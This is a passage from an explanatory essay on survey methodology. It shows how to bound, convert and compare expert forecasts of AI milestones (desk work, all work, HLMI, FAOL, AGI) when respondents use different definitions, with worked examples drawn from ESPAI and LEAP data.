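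The other limits come from assuming the most extreme beliefs that are still consistent. If the second three were certain of desk work by 2040, the average for desk work would be 85%, its upper limit. If the first three gave all work no chance, the average for all work would be 10%, its lower limit.

| Event by 2040 | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all desk work | 45% | 85% |
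| AI can do all work | 10% | 45% |

These ranges are wide, but they don't depend on guesses about anyone's beliefs. The 45% limits hold even if the organisers don't know how each expert interpreted the word, as long as every interpretation is at least as strict as "all desk work" and no stricter than "all work".

When a system could meet either of two definitions without meeting the other, neither definition is stricter overall, and the probability of meeting one doesn't limit the probability of meeting the other. For example, 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of general AI too strict in one way, because it includes robotics, and too loose in another, because it doesn't require working independently for long periods or having new scientific ideas. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, or do most remote jobs and fail to meet it.

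The method also assumes that people answer consistently. HLMI seems to imply FAOL, but researchers predicted a much later date for FAOL. Anyone who used their HLMI answers to set a minimum probability for FAOL would have set it far too high.

### Converting one answer into another

To get a single figure instead of a range, the organisers need to know how likely the strict event is if the loose one happens:

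P(strict by *t*) = P(loose by *t*) × P(strict by *t*, given loose by *t*).

Suppose all six people believe that, if AI can do all desk work by 2040, there is a 40% chance it can do all physical work by then too. Someone who gives a 70% chance that AI can do all desk work by 2040 must then give a 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% chance that it can do all work by then. Similarly, someone who gives all work a 20% chance must give desk work a 0.2 / 0.4 = 50% chance.

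| What the respondent took "AGI" to mean | Answer | Desk work by 2040 | All work by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all desk work | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| all desk work | 70% | 70% | 28% |
| all desk work | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| all work | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| all work | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| all work | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Average | 45% | 60% | 24% |

After conversion, the group's forecasts are 60% for desk work and 24% for all work. Much of the apparent disagreement came from respondents defining the word differently. Their original answers ranged from 10% to 80%, while the converted forecasts for all work range only from 10% to 32%.

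The result depends on the conditional probability of 40%, which has to come from the respondents. Dividing by it is especially risky. If the true figure were 20%, the person who gave all work a 30% chance would have to give desk work 150%, which is impossible. That person must put the conditional probability at 30% or more, so using one figure for everybody can contradict some of their answers.

The conditional probability also depends on when people expect the loose event. If AI masters desk work in 2030, engineers have ten years to solve robotics before 2040, and if it happens in 2038, they have two. Consider someone who gives desk work a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance in 2038. They think robotics has a 60% chance of catching up within ten years and a 10% chance within two. Their probability for all work by 2040 is

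0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28%,

which makes the conditional probability 0.28 / 0.8, or 35%. A respondent who expected desk work in 2030 or not at all would have a conditional probability of 60%, even with the same view of robotics. It may be easier to ask people how long they expect the gap between the two events to be, and calculate the rest.

### Estimating the effect of a definition

Organisers can also measure how far a change of definition moves people's answers, and use the difference to convert answers from one definition to the other. The simplest model is

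answer = belief + effect of definition + effect of format + error.

A person's "belief" here means the answer they would give, error aside, under a standard definition and format. If the organisers randomly assign definitions and formats, they can estimate the effect of the definition by comparing people who had the same format but different definitions.

Separate surveys can't show how much of the difference between their forecasts comes from definitions, question formats or respondents' beliefs. Suppose one survey uses a strict definition, asks for probabilities and gets 2060, while another uses a loose definition, asks for years and gets 2040. The 20-year gap could come entirely from the respondents' beliefs. Or their beliefs could be identical, with the definition adding 12 years and the format eight. The strict survey's respondents could even expect the same milestone ten years earlier,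 with the wording adding 30 years. Surveying more people in the same way would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much each factor contributed. A third survey with another definition and different respondents would add one more date but at least two more unknowns, the effect of its definition and the beliefs of its respondents.

ESPAI's design does better because, as AI Impacts explains, the team randomly assigned the definition and the format independently of each other. From the median answers that Adamczewski published for 2023, it is possible to work out the number of years until a 10% chance for all four combinations:

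| Format | HLMI | FAOL | Effect of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for years | 5 | 40 | 35 years |
| Asked for probabilities | 10 | 50 | 40 years |
| Effect of format | 5 years | 10 years | |

The simple model fits these medians fairly well. Asking about FAOL added 35 to 40 years and asking for probabilities added five to ten, so here the definition mattered far more than the format. But the estimated effect of the definition also includes the effects of everything else that differed between the two sets of questions. For example, FAOL respondents were first asked when particular jobs would be automated.

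The model does less well for the spread of individual answers. These are the numbers of years until a 50% chance, from people asked for years:

| Position among the answers | HLMI | FAOL | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15th percentile | 7 | 20 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Median | 20 | 70 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 85th percentile | 50 | 200 | 150 | 4.0 |

Subtracting 50 years from every FAOL answer would put HLMI 30 years in the past for someone who expects FAOL in 20 years. Dividing the number of years by about 3.5, which amounts to applying the model to its logarithm, works much better across this table. But the ratio varies with the probability. Among people asked for years, the median wait for FAOL was eight times as long as for HLMI at a 10% chance and only twice as long at a 90% chance. Even with random assignment and thousands of respondents, no single number converts FAOL dates into HLMI dates.

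Asking the same people about several milestones is another way to estimate the effect of differing definitions. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. For a majority of a panel agreeing that AGI exists, the even-odds dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The groups gave different dates for both milestones, but the gap between milestones was similar, at 20 years for experts and 19 for superforecasters.

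That is encouraging for anyone who wants to convert forecasts of one milestone into forecasts of the other. However, the AGI dates assume that a majority will agree before 2100, and the gaps would be longer without that assumption. A difference between two medians can also hide a lot of variation. Half the panel might expect AGI five years after the software milestone and the other half 40 years after it. The institute has each panelist's answers to both questions, so it could calculate the gap for each person and publish the range.
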